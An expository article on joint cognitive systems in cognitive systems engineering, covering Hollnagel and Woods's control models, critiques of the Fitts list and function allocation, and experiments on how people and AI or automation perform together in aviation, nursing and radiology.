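# Joint cognitive systems: analysing people and automation as one system

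## What a joint cognitive system is and how it keeps control

A joint cognitive system is a set of people and machines, along with the tools and rules they use, that an analyst treats as one unit. The unit pursues goals and keeps or loses control of what happens. The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel and the American researcher David Woods have developed the idea since the early 1980s, mostly for work in which mistakes can kill, such as running nuclear plants or flying airliners. They call the study and design of such systems cognitive systems engineering.

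The idea of a joint cognitive system owes much to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light on the control panel went out when the signal to open the valve stopped, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. Thinking that the reactor held too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The safety theories of the time could not explain how trained operators could so badly misunderstand what their own plant was doing. The misunderstanding arose from the valve, the light and the operators together, although an investigator could fault any one of them.

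Hollnagel was then working with researchers at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark on how operators handle incidents. According to Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding cognitive work*, they had event reports, interviews and recordings from several kinds of simulator, but no common framework to put them in. Flach (2017), in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, describes a further problem seen by their colleague Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer. Automation was moving people from direct control to supervision. No designer foresees every situation, so supervisors would eventually have to notice that the automatic rules did not fit, find the cause and improvise a response. The models then in use gave them little help. Most were linear and represented people as fairly simple information processors, according to Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*.

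Hollnagel and Woods named the field in their 1983 paper "Cognitive systems engineering: New wine in new bottles", reprinted in 1999. They reject the view that a human-machine system can be taken apart by mechanistic principles. They argue that the operator works with a mental model of the machine, and the machine embodies an "image" of the operator, meaning the designer's assumptions about the user. Good design makes this image match what users are actually like. Two books followed. *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005), with Hollnagel as its main author, gives the theory. *Joint Cognitive Systems: Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2006), led by Woods, gives more prominence to cases.

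### A definition by function

In their 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods required a cognitive system to show goal-directed behaviour based on manipulating symbols, and to use knowledge of itself and its surroundings to make and revise plans. In a passage that Flach quotes, they wrote that people obviously met these requirements, machines potentially did, and a person and a machine "regarded as a whole" definitely did.

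By 2005 the definition no longer mentioned symbols. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of both books for librarians, Bade (2008) defines a cognitive system in the new sense as one that can use its experience to change how it behaves, and does so in pursuit of "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is disorder, so an anti-entropic end is some form of order that the system maintains against disturbance, such as a steady reactor temperature or a car's place in its lane. The definition depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. Baxter can therefore count most living organisms, some machines and whole organisations as cognitive systems without first settling whether a computer thinks.

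A joint cognitive system is a cognitive system combined with something else that it uses in its work. According to Sanderson, this can be another cognitive system, a physical artefact such as a display, or a social artefact such as a rule. A person with a tool is therefore a joint system, and so are two people, but one person alone is not. Joint systems can also sit inside one another. A pilot with a checklist is part of the larger system of two pilots and an aircraft, which is part of an airline.

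This definition includes cases too trivial to study, such as a person with a pencil. In practice, Baxter says, the field limits itself to cases with at least one of three features: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable to its user, or the process runs at its own pace. The third feature limits the time available, which is central to the theory of control described below.

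Control matters more here than output. In an example from the 2005 book, a dancer on a line produces nothing but is in control while keeping balance. According to the book, in a passage that Bade cites, the purpose of the joint system is in practice often that of its human part, though an organisation may have purposes of its own. This is a large assumption, and a convenient one because it lets an analyst judge whether the system is in control without first asking whether its parts have the same goal.

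### Co-agency and the system's boundary

Hollnagel and Woods describe people and machines in terms of co-agency, meaning that they act together. A driver and car act together on the road, for example, so the behaviour to explain is that of the pair. Most studies instead treat the person and the machine as separate and describe how they interact through an interface.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, give an argument for the change that starts from the machine. Engineers can describe a machine as a finite automaton, with a set of internal states S, a set of inputs We and a set of outputs O. Two rules complete the description. One takes the present state and the input and gives the next state; the other takes the same pair and gives the output:

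λ: S × We → S  
δ: S × We → O

The rules cover only the inputs that the designer listed. If the user does something else, the machine may do nothing or fall back to a default state. Worse, it may register the action as a different, valid input and enter a state nobody anticipated. To prevent this, the designer has to assume that each display will lead the user to one of the listed inputs, and so has to model the user as a second automaton. But people read the same display differently in different circumstances. If the model can't predict their responses, it can't predict the machine's behaviour either, because the machine's next state depends on what they do. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that the terms used to describe one half of the pair will probably have to be used for the other, and they give this as the reason for introducing joint cognitive systems.

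The argument shows that a machine's specification cannot by itself predict what will happen in use. This only partly weakens the case for studying people and machines separately. After an accident, an investigator still needs the automaton description to learn that the pilot pressed a button for which no rule existed.

What an analyst should include in a joint cognitive system depends on the question being asked. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, treats driver and car as a single "joint driver-vehicle system". An engineer who wants to know whether a new cruise control keeps a safe distance can include the driver, the car and its automatic functions, and treat other traffic as the environment. Someone who asks why a firm's delivery drivers keep braking late will also need to include the dispatcher and the delivery schedule. According to *Work with technology*,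 a control-room system sometimes ends at the walls of the room, but often has to include management, training, safety policies and software design.

In *Design of joint systems*, Norros and Salo are sympathetic to the approach but have reservations. They observe that the idea of people and technology as a functional unity is not new, and they find it unclear whether the world the system works on lies inside or outside it. They also note that the boundary follows the analyst's purpose and not the reasons of the people who do the work. This concern is fair, since an analyst employed by the delivery firm could draw the boundary to exclude the schedule. Baxter asks analysts to state their boundaries explicitly, which lets readers notice such a choice but does not prevent it.

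### Agents, artefacts and world

Woods's cognitive systems triad includes the external world, with its demands, constraints and pace of change, alongside agents and artefacts. According to Sanderson, Woods holds that analysts cannot study the three separately and then combine the results, because in complex work each depends on the other two.

A study of operating theatres by Richard Cook and Woods illustrates what he means. Anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, and they needed to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker report that, to get a screen that let them do so, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and then called up that window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, though it had to be rebuilt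 before every procedure. This work arose from how the equipment behaved, what the operation demanded and what the teams knew about both, so testing the monitor or the staff separately would not have revealed it.

Sanderson says that researchers must collect data from qualified people who face the authentic demands of their work with representative tools. Woods's practical compromise is the "staged world", a simulated situation that keeps those demands while making the investigation more efficient.

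The 2005 book distinguishes artefacts that amplify from artefacts that interpret. An amplifying tool works as an extension of the body. The operator experiences the world through it, as a driver feels the road surface through the steering wheel, and the book calls this the embodiment relation. The joint system has the tool's range of responses in addition to the person's, so it can cope with more kinds of disturbance. An interpreting tool stands between the operator and the process and handles all communication between them, so the operator comes to know the display instead of the process. The valve light at Three Mile Island was a bad interpreting tool. The book calls this second kind of relation hermeneutic and warns, in a passage that Bade quotes, that the operator may have only "representation-dependent shallow knowledge".

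Hollnagel and Woods want designers to aim for embodiment, and they suspect that more sophisticated computer functions lead away from it. Their advice is easier to follow when designing a car than a power plant. Operators cannot look into a reactor core, so they will always depend on some interpretation. Designers may be able to offer them no more than a second, independent indication to check that interpretation against.

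### The control cycle and its four modes

Hollnagel and colleagues define a driver and car, taken together, as in control of a situation if no unexpected conditions arise, or if the pair can avoid the unwanted outcomes of those that do. A driver and car that skid on ice are therefore still in control if they can recover.

Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model, published in 1993 and central to the 2005 book, describes how a joint cognitive system keeps control. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, by Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, applies the model to crews in a flight simulator and describes it as a loop. The crew's current understanding of the situation leads to actions on the process, in this case the flight of the aircraft. Those actions combine with outside events and disturbances to produce new events and feedback, which in turn modify the crew's understanding.

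The loop comes from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, and it has no natural starting point. In Hollnagel and Woods's model, people search for information, guided by what they already believe, whereas in the information-processing models they opposed, a stimulus arrives and the person responds. This helps explain why the operators at Three Mile Island, who believed that the reactor held too much water, relied on a level gauge whose reading matched that belief.

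To choose an action, an operator draws on two stocks that Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, in *Testing Hollnagel’s Contextual Control Model*, describe. One is the set of actions that he or she can carry out and that make sense in the context. The other is the set of plans, procedures and rules of thumb that guide the choice. How orderly the choice is varies with circumstances, and the model distinguishes four degrees of order, the control modes:

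| Control mode | Goals in view | Time, as the operator perceives it | Evaluation of results | Basis for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

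In the strategic mode, the operator works towards long-term goals. In the tactical mode, the operator follows known procedures and looks less far ahead. In the opportunistic mode, the operator reacts to whatever stands out, often an alarm or a flashing light, though people sometimes work this way on purpose to explore an unfamiliar problem. In the scrambled mode, where most errors happen, the operator is close to panic.

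Time does most to move a system from one mode to another. Each pass round the loop takes time, and the system keeps up only if

time to understand + time to choose + time to act ≤ time available.

As the margin shrinks, the operator saves time in the easiest ways, by checking results less carefully and choosing by habit. In the model, *perceived* time is decisive, so a loss of control can reinforce itself. If an operator in the scrambled mode does the wrong thing, the goal is further off and there is less time left to reach it, so the next choice is even more hurried. A correct action, even a lucky one, brings the goal nearer, which makes the operator feel that there is more time and improves control. According to Stanton and colleagues, perceived time depends on the time actually available, how fast the process changes, the operator's competence, the organisation's support and the design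 of the interface. Several of these factors are external to the operator, which is a reason to call the control mode a property of the joint system.

Stanton and colleagues also ran what they consider the first independent test of the model. They had 24 teams of four people balance a simulated gas network for about an hour, and a researcher coded the video minute by minute into the four modes. The model predicts that teams pass through the modes in order. Of the 280 changes of mode in their table, 275 were between adjacent modes. Two went straight from strategic to opportunistic, and three went from tactical to scrambled, which the model allows occasionally. The fit is impressive, but the coder was trained in the scheme and may have recorded the changes as more gradual than they were. A second coder checked only three of the tapes, and the two coders' results correlated at 0.79. The task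 may also never have changed fast enough to throw a team from strategic control into scrambled.

The effect of working arrangements on the control modes is more telling for the joint view. Teams in one room spent more time in tactical control than separated teams who used the same abstract display, and less time in scrambled control than separated teams who used a realistic display. The groups did not differ in experience.

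The modes measure how orderly control is, but a system can calmly follow its plan and still be badly mistaken about the world. At Three Mile Island, the operators had been trained not to let the reactor's cooling system fill up completely, and they followed that training when they cut back the water. By the table above, that looks like tactical control, even though they had misjudged the state of the reactor.

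### Four layers at once

Describing driving takes more than one control loop, since a driver may hold the lane, overtake a lorry and monitor the fuel at the same time. In the Extended Control Model, presented in the 2005 book, several loops run simultaneously. Older models also had levels of control, but in those models control switched from one level to another. Hollnagel and colleagues had worked out the version for cars before the book.

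*Tracking* maintains speed, distance and position in the lane. It relies on feedback and corrections that take less than a second, which a skilled driver hardly notices making. *Regulating* sets the targets for tracking, such as the speed to hold or the place to take among other cars. Its actions last from a second to a minute, and unusual manoeuvres take a lot of attention. *Monitoring* follows the state of the car, the traffic, the road signs and the hazards, and produces the plans that regulating and tracking carry out. It lasts from ten minutes to the whole trip. *Targeting* sets the destination and the criteria for the drive, mostly before departure. The driver gets no simple feedback on it, only a loose sense of whether the trip is going well. In the cars of the early 2000s, tracking was heavily automated, but monitoring and targeting were barely automated at all.

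The 2005 book says that the assumption of multiple layers is crucial but their number is not, and Woltjer and colleagues tried versions with three and five layers before settling on four for the cockpit. Such a model describes events more than it predicts them, and Hollnagel and colleagues call theirs qualitative. Its main use is to trace how disturbances spread through the layers, both downward with goals and upward with feedback.

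A driver on a motorway has a planned route and time to spare, then learns by phone that a meeting will start half an hour early. This disturbance enters at the targeting layer, as a new arrival time, and its effects pass down through the other layers. Monitoring produces a faster plan, regulating sets a higher speed and shorter gaps, and tracking has less room for error. Control is still tactical until the traffic thickens. The driver then stops planning and takes whichever gap opens, which is opportunistic control, and no longer looks far enough ahead to see the queue forming round the bend. A sharp swerve sets off the car's stability system. This second disturbance starts at the tracking layer and passes up, because the car now brakes and turns in a way that the driver did not intend and has to understand. Understanding, choosing and acting take longer than the second or two available,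 so control becomes scrambled and the driver stamps on a pedal more or less at random.

In a simulator study by Woltjer and colleagues, a crew similarly moved from opportunistic towards scrambled control after a bird strike, when a short turn back to the airport left too little time for the actions they still had to take. The driver could have stopped the decline in control earlier by slowing down and accepting a late arrival. That change at the targeting layer would have given all the other layers more time.

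## Why Hollnagel and Woods reject dividing tasks between people and machines

The stability system in that car brakes and steers because an engineer decided that a machine should do this part of driving. Engineers call this function allocation. The textbook procedure is to split the work into functions, compare a person with a machine on each one, and assign it to whichever performs better. Hollnagel and Woods object that this procedure treats the person and the machine separately before anyone has asked how they will act together.

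### The Fitts list and what it assumes

The comparison goes back to a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited. It contains eleven statements about what people and machines do better, now known as the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint all eleven. They include these:

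| People surpass machines at | Machines surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning inductively | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Exercising judgment | Doing many different things at once |

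A designer who followed the list would have a machine update the position of every aircraft, which is routine work, and leave the controller to decide what to do when a pilot reports a sick passenger. Specialists later nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A 1997 review that de Winter and Dodou cite found that the approach and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating tasks.

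The report compared people only with "present-day machines" and said that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. The procedure developed from it depends on stronger assumptions. It assumes that functions are separable, so that the designer can compare performers on one at a time, that each performer's abilities are fixed, and that moving a function to a machine leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, adds that the designer must be able to list every necessary function in advance, which is possible only if working conditions are stable.

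### Are functions separable?

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described research that modelled an alarm and the operator who answers it as two decision-makers in series. The pair could do worse than the machine alone, even though their tasks seem cleanly divided, with the machine detecting and the person deciding. The pair's performance depended mainly on how readily the machine raised an alarm, how busy the operator was and how the operator monitored the process.

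Some invented numbers show how this can happen. If a fault is present in a proportion p of readings, and the detector catches a proportion h of faults and raises a false alarm on a proportion f of healthy readings, then the chance that an alarm is genuine is

P(fault | alarm) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose one reading in a thousand comes from a fault, and a detector catches 95% of faults but also raises false alarms on 5% of healthy readings. About 2% of its alarms are then genuine. Engineers could raise its threshold without changing its underlying sensitivity. If the signals are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, a threshold that cut false alarms to 0.1% of healthy readings would catch only 58% of faults, but about 37% of the alarms would be genuine.

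Anyone who tests the detector alone may well prefer the lower threshold, because it misses far fewer faults. But a busy operator who learns that 98 in 100 alarms are false may stop checking them, and the operator and detector together will then miss faults that the detector caught. The engineer can still assign detection to the machine, but can't choose the best detector without knowing who will respond to its alarms and what else that person has to do.

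Hollnagel and Dekker say that one part can generally substitute for another only if the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. These conditions hold well enough for light bulbs, but seldom for work in which a person's next action depends on what a machine has just done.

### Are abilities fixed?

Machines have changed a great deal since 1951, and few people would now put storing large amounts of information in the list's human column. Updating the list would fix that, but it would not address changes in ability that the allocation itself causes.

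Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with human operators that it was meant to eliminate. Hollnagel and Dekker explain one of these ironies. A supervisor who lacks the skill to do the job does not know what to look for when monitoring the machine, and is of no use when it fails. Skill comes from practice, which supervisors no longer get once the machine does the job. Woods extended the worry to thinking. Recognising a computer's bad answer takes some expertise, and a user who only accepts or rejects answers may never acquire it.

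The comparison of person and machine is therefore accurate only at the time it is made. If a designer automates a task because people are slightly worse at it, they may be much worse at it some years later.

### The substitution myth

In 1997, Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings coined the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods mainly criticize this belief in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (2002). They argue that counting who does what cannot work because the real effects of automation are qualitative: it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together."

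The layout of an integrated circuit is a good example. Connecting the components is repetitive and involves many wires at once, so under the Fitts list it goes to the machine. In an account from 1984 that Woods quotes, the program does almost all of the job but leaves five wires unconnected. An experienced engineer is supposed to finish it, but doesn't know why the program placed things as it did or why the last wires would not fit, and has to rethink the problem from the beginning. Engineers who did the whole layout themselves already knew the reasons for the early choices when they reached the last wires. This recovery work is new, as is the work of describing the circuit in a form that the program accepts and judging whether the result is usable. A list of functions based on the old way of working would include none of these tasks.

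In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues find the same pattern in other promised benefits. Automation meant to free people from work also creates new mental work, often at the wrong times. When it is meant to reduce how much people need to know, it also requires them to know new things, and may leave them with too little context to make a decision.

### Technicians and an expert system

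Woods's 1985 article examines a hypothetical "computer consultant", modelled on the expert systems of the time, programs that applied specialists' rules to a problem. The program asks for data and offers a conclusion, which the user can accept or reject. Its builders concentrate on making the answers usually correct and leave the user to gather the data and filter out bad answers. The user in effect becomes the interface between the machine and the world.

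This puts the user in what Woods calls a responsibility-authority double bind. The user is responsible for the outcome but has no part in the reasoning, and can err either by overriding a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one. Woods expected users to escape the bind by always rejecting or always accepting the machine's answers. By contrast, people who refer a case to a human specialist usually hand over both authority and responsibility.

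Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied a real arrangement of this kind, in which technicians of varying experience used an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. The program directed the diagnosis by question and answer, and the technician supplied the data. According to Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, the arrangement was brittle when someone had to deal with situations the program's builders had not foreseen, slips in following its instructions, or bugs in the program itself. Success in these cases depended on the technician knowing the equipment well and taking an active part in the diagnosis, which the design had not made part of the technician's job.

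The study is good evidence that a machine's users need to do more than feed it data. It is weaker evidence against function allocation in general, since a designer could respond by allocating the checking to the technician and providing the means to do it. Similar failures occur without computers. Woods and colleagues report that some nuclear plant operators working from paper instructions kept following them after circumstances had changed, while others saw that the instructions no longer fitted but adapted them badly.

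### Strong silent automation and stretched systems

Woods calls machines "strong silent automation" when they can do a great deal but do not show people what they are doing or will do next. The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme case. As Hollnagel and Dekker recount, Boeing added software that could push the nose down, partly so that the aircraft would handle like earlier models and pilots would need no new training. Boeing did not tell pilots or airlines about the software, which contributed to two fatal crashes. The allocation would have looked harmless on a list of functions, because it assigned a small correction to a machine that could make it reliably.

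Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two properties that designers should build in from the beginning. Observability means people can see what the automation is doing and will do next. Directability means they can redirect it easily when they see a need to intervene. Both are properties of the relationship between people and automation, so comparing the person with the machine would not reveal that they were missing.

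Even automation that works well may not reduce anyone's workload. According to the law of stretched systems, which Hollnagel credits to Lawrence Hirschhorn, people use every improvement to increase the intensity and tempo of the work, until the system is again at full capacity. In Hollnagel's example from air traffic control, each arriving aircraft requires about 14 radio transmissions, so 50 arrivals an hour require 700. Saving one second on each would free more than 11 minutes in the hour. If the law holds, the airport will fill those minutes with more aircraft. The European programme to modernise air traffic control planned for this kind of use. Its targets included three times the capacity at half the cost and a tenfold improvement in safety.

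"Law" is too strong a word, since the statement gives no rate and no conditions under which it would fail. Where demand is limited, a faster machine may leave people with time to spare. The statement is still a useful warning to designers that a time saving measured in a trial may be gone a year after the system enters service.

### Overlap instead of division

Hollnagel's alternative is function congruence, or function matching. Designers deliberately give some functions to both the person and the machine, so that the joint system can redistribute them as needs change. In a car, both the driver and the cruise control can hold a speed. The cruise control may do it on an empty motorway and the driver in thick traffic, and each can take over from the other. Designers aim for the pair always to have enough capability to stay in control. Hollnagel warns that if automation takes over both detecting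 and correcting problems, people lose information about what the system is doing and so lose control.

When a user has decisions to make, Woods wants the machine to act more like a member of the user's staff. It might criticise a plan, point out a side effect or recall a forgotten requirement. He draws on studies of how advisers at a university computer centre dealt with the people who came to them. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for some facts, thought for a while and gave a solution with little explanation. The solution often fitted a slightly different problem from the one the person had. In the better meetings, the adviser and the person shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

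Overlap creates difficulties that the proposal tends to leave out. People must keep practising functions that a machine usually performs, and everyone must know who is doing what at any moment. The proposal also still relies on comparing people with machines. Hollnagel describes congruence as choosing from "a set of possible function allocations", and his slides include what amounts to a two-entry Fitts list, with humans good at anticipatory control and technology at compensatory control.

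### The case for the Fitts list

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory whose purpose, on their reading, is to explain and predict which functions people automate. They judge it by six criteria that other researchers had proposed for models in cognitive science. They find its assumptions plausible, because performance is the main reason for automating anything, and its explanation consistent with what psychologists know. They also find it easy to interpret and simpler than any rival. They say it describes existing systems well, because machines mostly collect data and run automatic controls while people diagnose, plan and decide, and they support this by quoting an article that Hollnagel co-wrote. Finally, they say it generalises across physical and mental functions and, "more arguably", across time.

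They also argue that the critics have misread Fitts. The 1951 report urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over after a breakdown. It warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their manual skill, and it recommended active roles for operators. Critics later cited these same problems in their objections to the list.

This answers the charge that Fitts and his co-authors were naive. It is a weaker defence of the list, because de Winter and Dodou accept that the list does not model these problems, and Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. Much of the disagreement also arises because the two sides are judging different things. A theory can correctly predict that designers will automate routine work without predicting whether the resulting systems will be safe. The claim that the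 list generalises across time has weakened too. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou could still say that the human's role in highly automated systems was to recognise patterns, reason inductively and improvise, but AI systems now do a good deal of all three.

Their complaint about the alternatives is harder to answer. They write that theories of complementarity give no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function, and are difficult to falsify. An engineer has to decide whether the software or the pilot will lower the landing gear. "Make them get along together" does not settle that, and a theory that leaves such questions open will have little influence on what engineers build.

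### The dispute over levels of automation

Many researchers tried to improve on the Fitts list by replacing the choice between person and machine with a scale. The best-known scale, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, has ten levels. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer acts and ignores the person. In between, the computer may suggest an action, carry it out if the person approves, or carry it out unless the person vetoes it in time. Later versions set a separate level for each stage of the work, from gathering information to acting on it.

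In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop debating how to define such levels. Bradshaw and colleagues agree, and add that no single level describes a mission, because a mission consists of many functions that run at once and change as it proceeds. They also object that the levels do not form a consistent order, because a machine's ability to look after itself is different from its freedom to act. The early Mars rovers had more ability to look after themselves than freedom to act, since NASA feared an expensive failure and had a large team of engineers direct them closely.

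David Kaber, who had helped to develop one of the scales, reviewed the assumptions behind them in 2018 and wanted researchers to improve the frameworks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning replied that it might be better to abandon them.

Levels-of-automation scales give designers a useful vocabulary for saying who must approve an action, but they can mislead about who is in control. The expert system that Roth and colleagues studied only gave advice, so it would rank low on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In practice, it chose the questions and directed the diagnosis, and the technician had little authority beyond rejecting the result.

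The critics are right that designers cannot find a good way to divide tasks by testing the person and the machine separately. Their best evidence is that automation creates new work and causes people to lose skills. But they have not shown that designers can avoid dividing tasks altogether. Designers should treat a division of tasks as a prediction about how the person and machine will perform together, and they need to test it on the pair, including in cases the machine gets wrong.

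## What experiments on people and machines together have found

Nobody would need to test a pair if separate tests of the person and the machine could show how well the two would do together. Hollnagel and Woods hold that they cannot, and some arithmetic shows how much separate tests leave open. Suppose that a person working alone is right in a share H of cases, a machine working alone is right in a share A, and their errors are unrelated. If both have the right answer, the pair will normally give it, and if neither has it, the pair will normally be wrong. Everything else depends on the cases that only one of them gets right. If the pair settles a share r of those correctly, its accuracy is

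J = HA + r[H(1 − A) + A(1 − H)].

A person and a machine that are each right 80% of the time could together be right in 64% to 96% of cases. Separate tests do not measure how often the pair is right, which depends on factors such as what the display shows, who answers first and whether the person can tell when the machine is wrong.

A person and a machine can perform worse together when the machine is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality. Recruiters with the better tool evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

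### Staged worlds

Whether researchers find such effects depends on which features of real work they keep in the experiment. In a lecture to cognitive scientists, *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, Woods (1994) described what he saw in cockpits, operating theatres and control rooms. Quiet periods alternate with busy ones, and practitioners who notice something odd often check first whether a colleague or the automation has just done something to the process.

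A simple laboratory task removes most of the context of real work. A volunteer classifying alarms one at a time has no colleague who might have caused one and no second emergency to handle. Observing real work preserves that context, but serious failures are rare and no two are alike. In a staged world, the tools and demands stay realistic, but the researcher chooses the problem in advance and can give the same one to every team.

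Woods did not want researchers to abandon the laboratory. He warned that researchers can miss the phenomena they claim to study if they look only for general laws, and that they become preoccupied with short-term concerns if they look only at one workplace. Staged worlds are expensive because they need specialists to write the scenarios and working professionals to take part, so the samples are usually small.

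### Airline crews in a simulator

Woltjer and colleagues analysed two experiments in a full-flight research simulator at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). Twelve airline crews flew a simulated Boeing 747 and ten flew a simulated Airbus A330. In the 747, a change in the wind forced the crews to abandon the landing. The autopilot then stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike disabled one engine and damaged two more. The A330 crews took off from Amsterdam, and the oil in one engine soon overheated. Lightning then made the automatic thrust control unreliable in a way that no manual described, while a storm approached the airport they had just left.

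The researchers scored the crew and the automation as one system. They sorted what the pilots and the aircraft's systems did into the four layers of the Extended Control Model, working mainly from video and audio recordings. For the 747, they also assigned a control mode to each phase of the flight. The autopilot failure shows why they included the automation, because crews in the same aircraft divided the work with the autopilot differently. Two crews disconnected the autopilot when it failed and never reconsidered using it. Another crew had already switched it off, so they did not notice the fault, and later turned it on again to reduce their workload.

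Three industry experts separately rated each crew by the share of listed desirable actions it completed, such as pulling back the thrust levers on the damaged engines. The researchers compared these ratings with the control modes of nine of the 747 crews. On the second approach to the runway, the three crews whose control was at least partly strategic each completed 75% of the listed actions. Two crews whose control was partly scrambled completed 0% and 13%. The ratings matched the control modes less closely for engine handling, where one crew in opportunistic control scored 57%, the same as two crews with more orderly control.

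In the A330, the four crews with the highest ratings for anticipation flew on to Brussels, while most of the others returned to Amsterdam, where there was a storm. In the five minutes after deciding to cancel the flight, planning made up 76% of the recorded activities of crews that landed in Brussels and 52% of those of crews that landed in Amsterdam. Avoiding a landing in Amsterdam was one of the six items in the anticipation rating, so the ratings partly reflected where crews landed. On the other five items, the four crews still met three to five, and the others two or three.

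Woltjer and colleagues did not statistically test the match between control modes and ratings, because they did not consider the two scales comparable. They had also picked the nine 747 crews from the upper and lower ends of the ratings, which makes a pattern easier to see. A more serious limitation is that nobody measured the crew or the automation alone. The studies show that researchers can score a joint cognitive system and that experts broadly agree with the scores, but not that scoring the crew and the automation separately would have missed anything.

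### Joint Activity Testing and the nursing experiment

Joint Activity Testing, which researchers at Ohio State University began to develop in 2020, comes closer to testing the claim. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe the method as measuring a person and machine together as the challenge increases, to anticipate how the pair will respond to untested situations. A pair that does well on ordinary cases may still do very badly on hard ones. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) therefore propose, in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, that evaluators should at a minimum measure people and AI together and include cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly.

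They applied the method to AI that warns nurses of patients who are about to deteriorate. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged ten historical intensive-care cases. The participants saw each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details with no AI, with the AI's percentage estimate that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both the estimate and the annotations. They then rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. They performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who had an emergency and low for the others.

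*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100% is possible because the measure is not a share of correct answers. It is the change in concern, divided by how far apart participants placed emergency and non-emergency patients without AI:

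change = (shift in concern in the right direction) ÷ (concern for emergencies − concern for non-emergencies, both without AI).

Suppose that participants without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for stable patients, a gap of 4 points. If a misleading prediction lowers concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 3, the loss is 100% of that gap, and the patient causes as much concern as a stable one. If concern falls to 2.2, the loss is 120%, and the patient causes less concern than a stable one. The 120% figure does not mean that participants made 120% more mistakes.

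The result is good evidence for the joint view because testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have given encouraging results. Nurses without AI easily handled some cases that the algorithm had trouble with, so each seemed able to make up for the other's weaknesses. But when the algorithm was wrong about those easy cases, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. The value of r was low in the cases where the nurses' own judgement should have helped most.

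Explanatory annotations did not solve the problem. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the annotations did not support the wrong prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. Annotations alone shifted judgement in the same directions, but less. In follow-up analyses, participants could not reliably tell when the AI was right. The researchers think that seeing the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient, not that participants were lazy or knowingly left the decision to the machine.

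Much of this would be lost in an average. If a hospital's AI were as helpful as in the best cases for nine patients in ten, and as misleading as in the worst cases for the tenth, the average change would be a gain of about 43%, but one patient in ten would still receive roughly the wrong level of concern.

The researchers chose cases to cover a range of AI performance, so the experiment does not show how often such failures happen in hospitals. It also falls short of a staged world in some ways. Most participants were undergraduates, who took part through a course. They had no patient to examine, no colleague to ask and no other work to do, and with only ten cases they had little chance to learn where the algorithm was weak. The analysis accounted for clinical experience, but only 12 participants were licensed nurses, too few to show much about experienced staff.

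*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. The accuracy of more experienced radiologists also fell, but by less.

### Pairs compared with the better partner

The nursing experiment compares people who have AI with people who do not, so it does not show whether the AI would have done better alone. It can show *augmentation*, which means that the pair does better than the person alone, but not *synergy*, which means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

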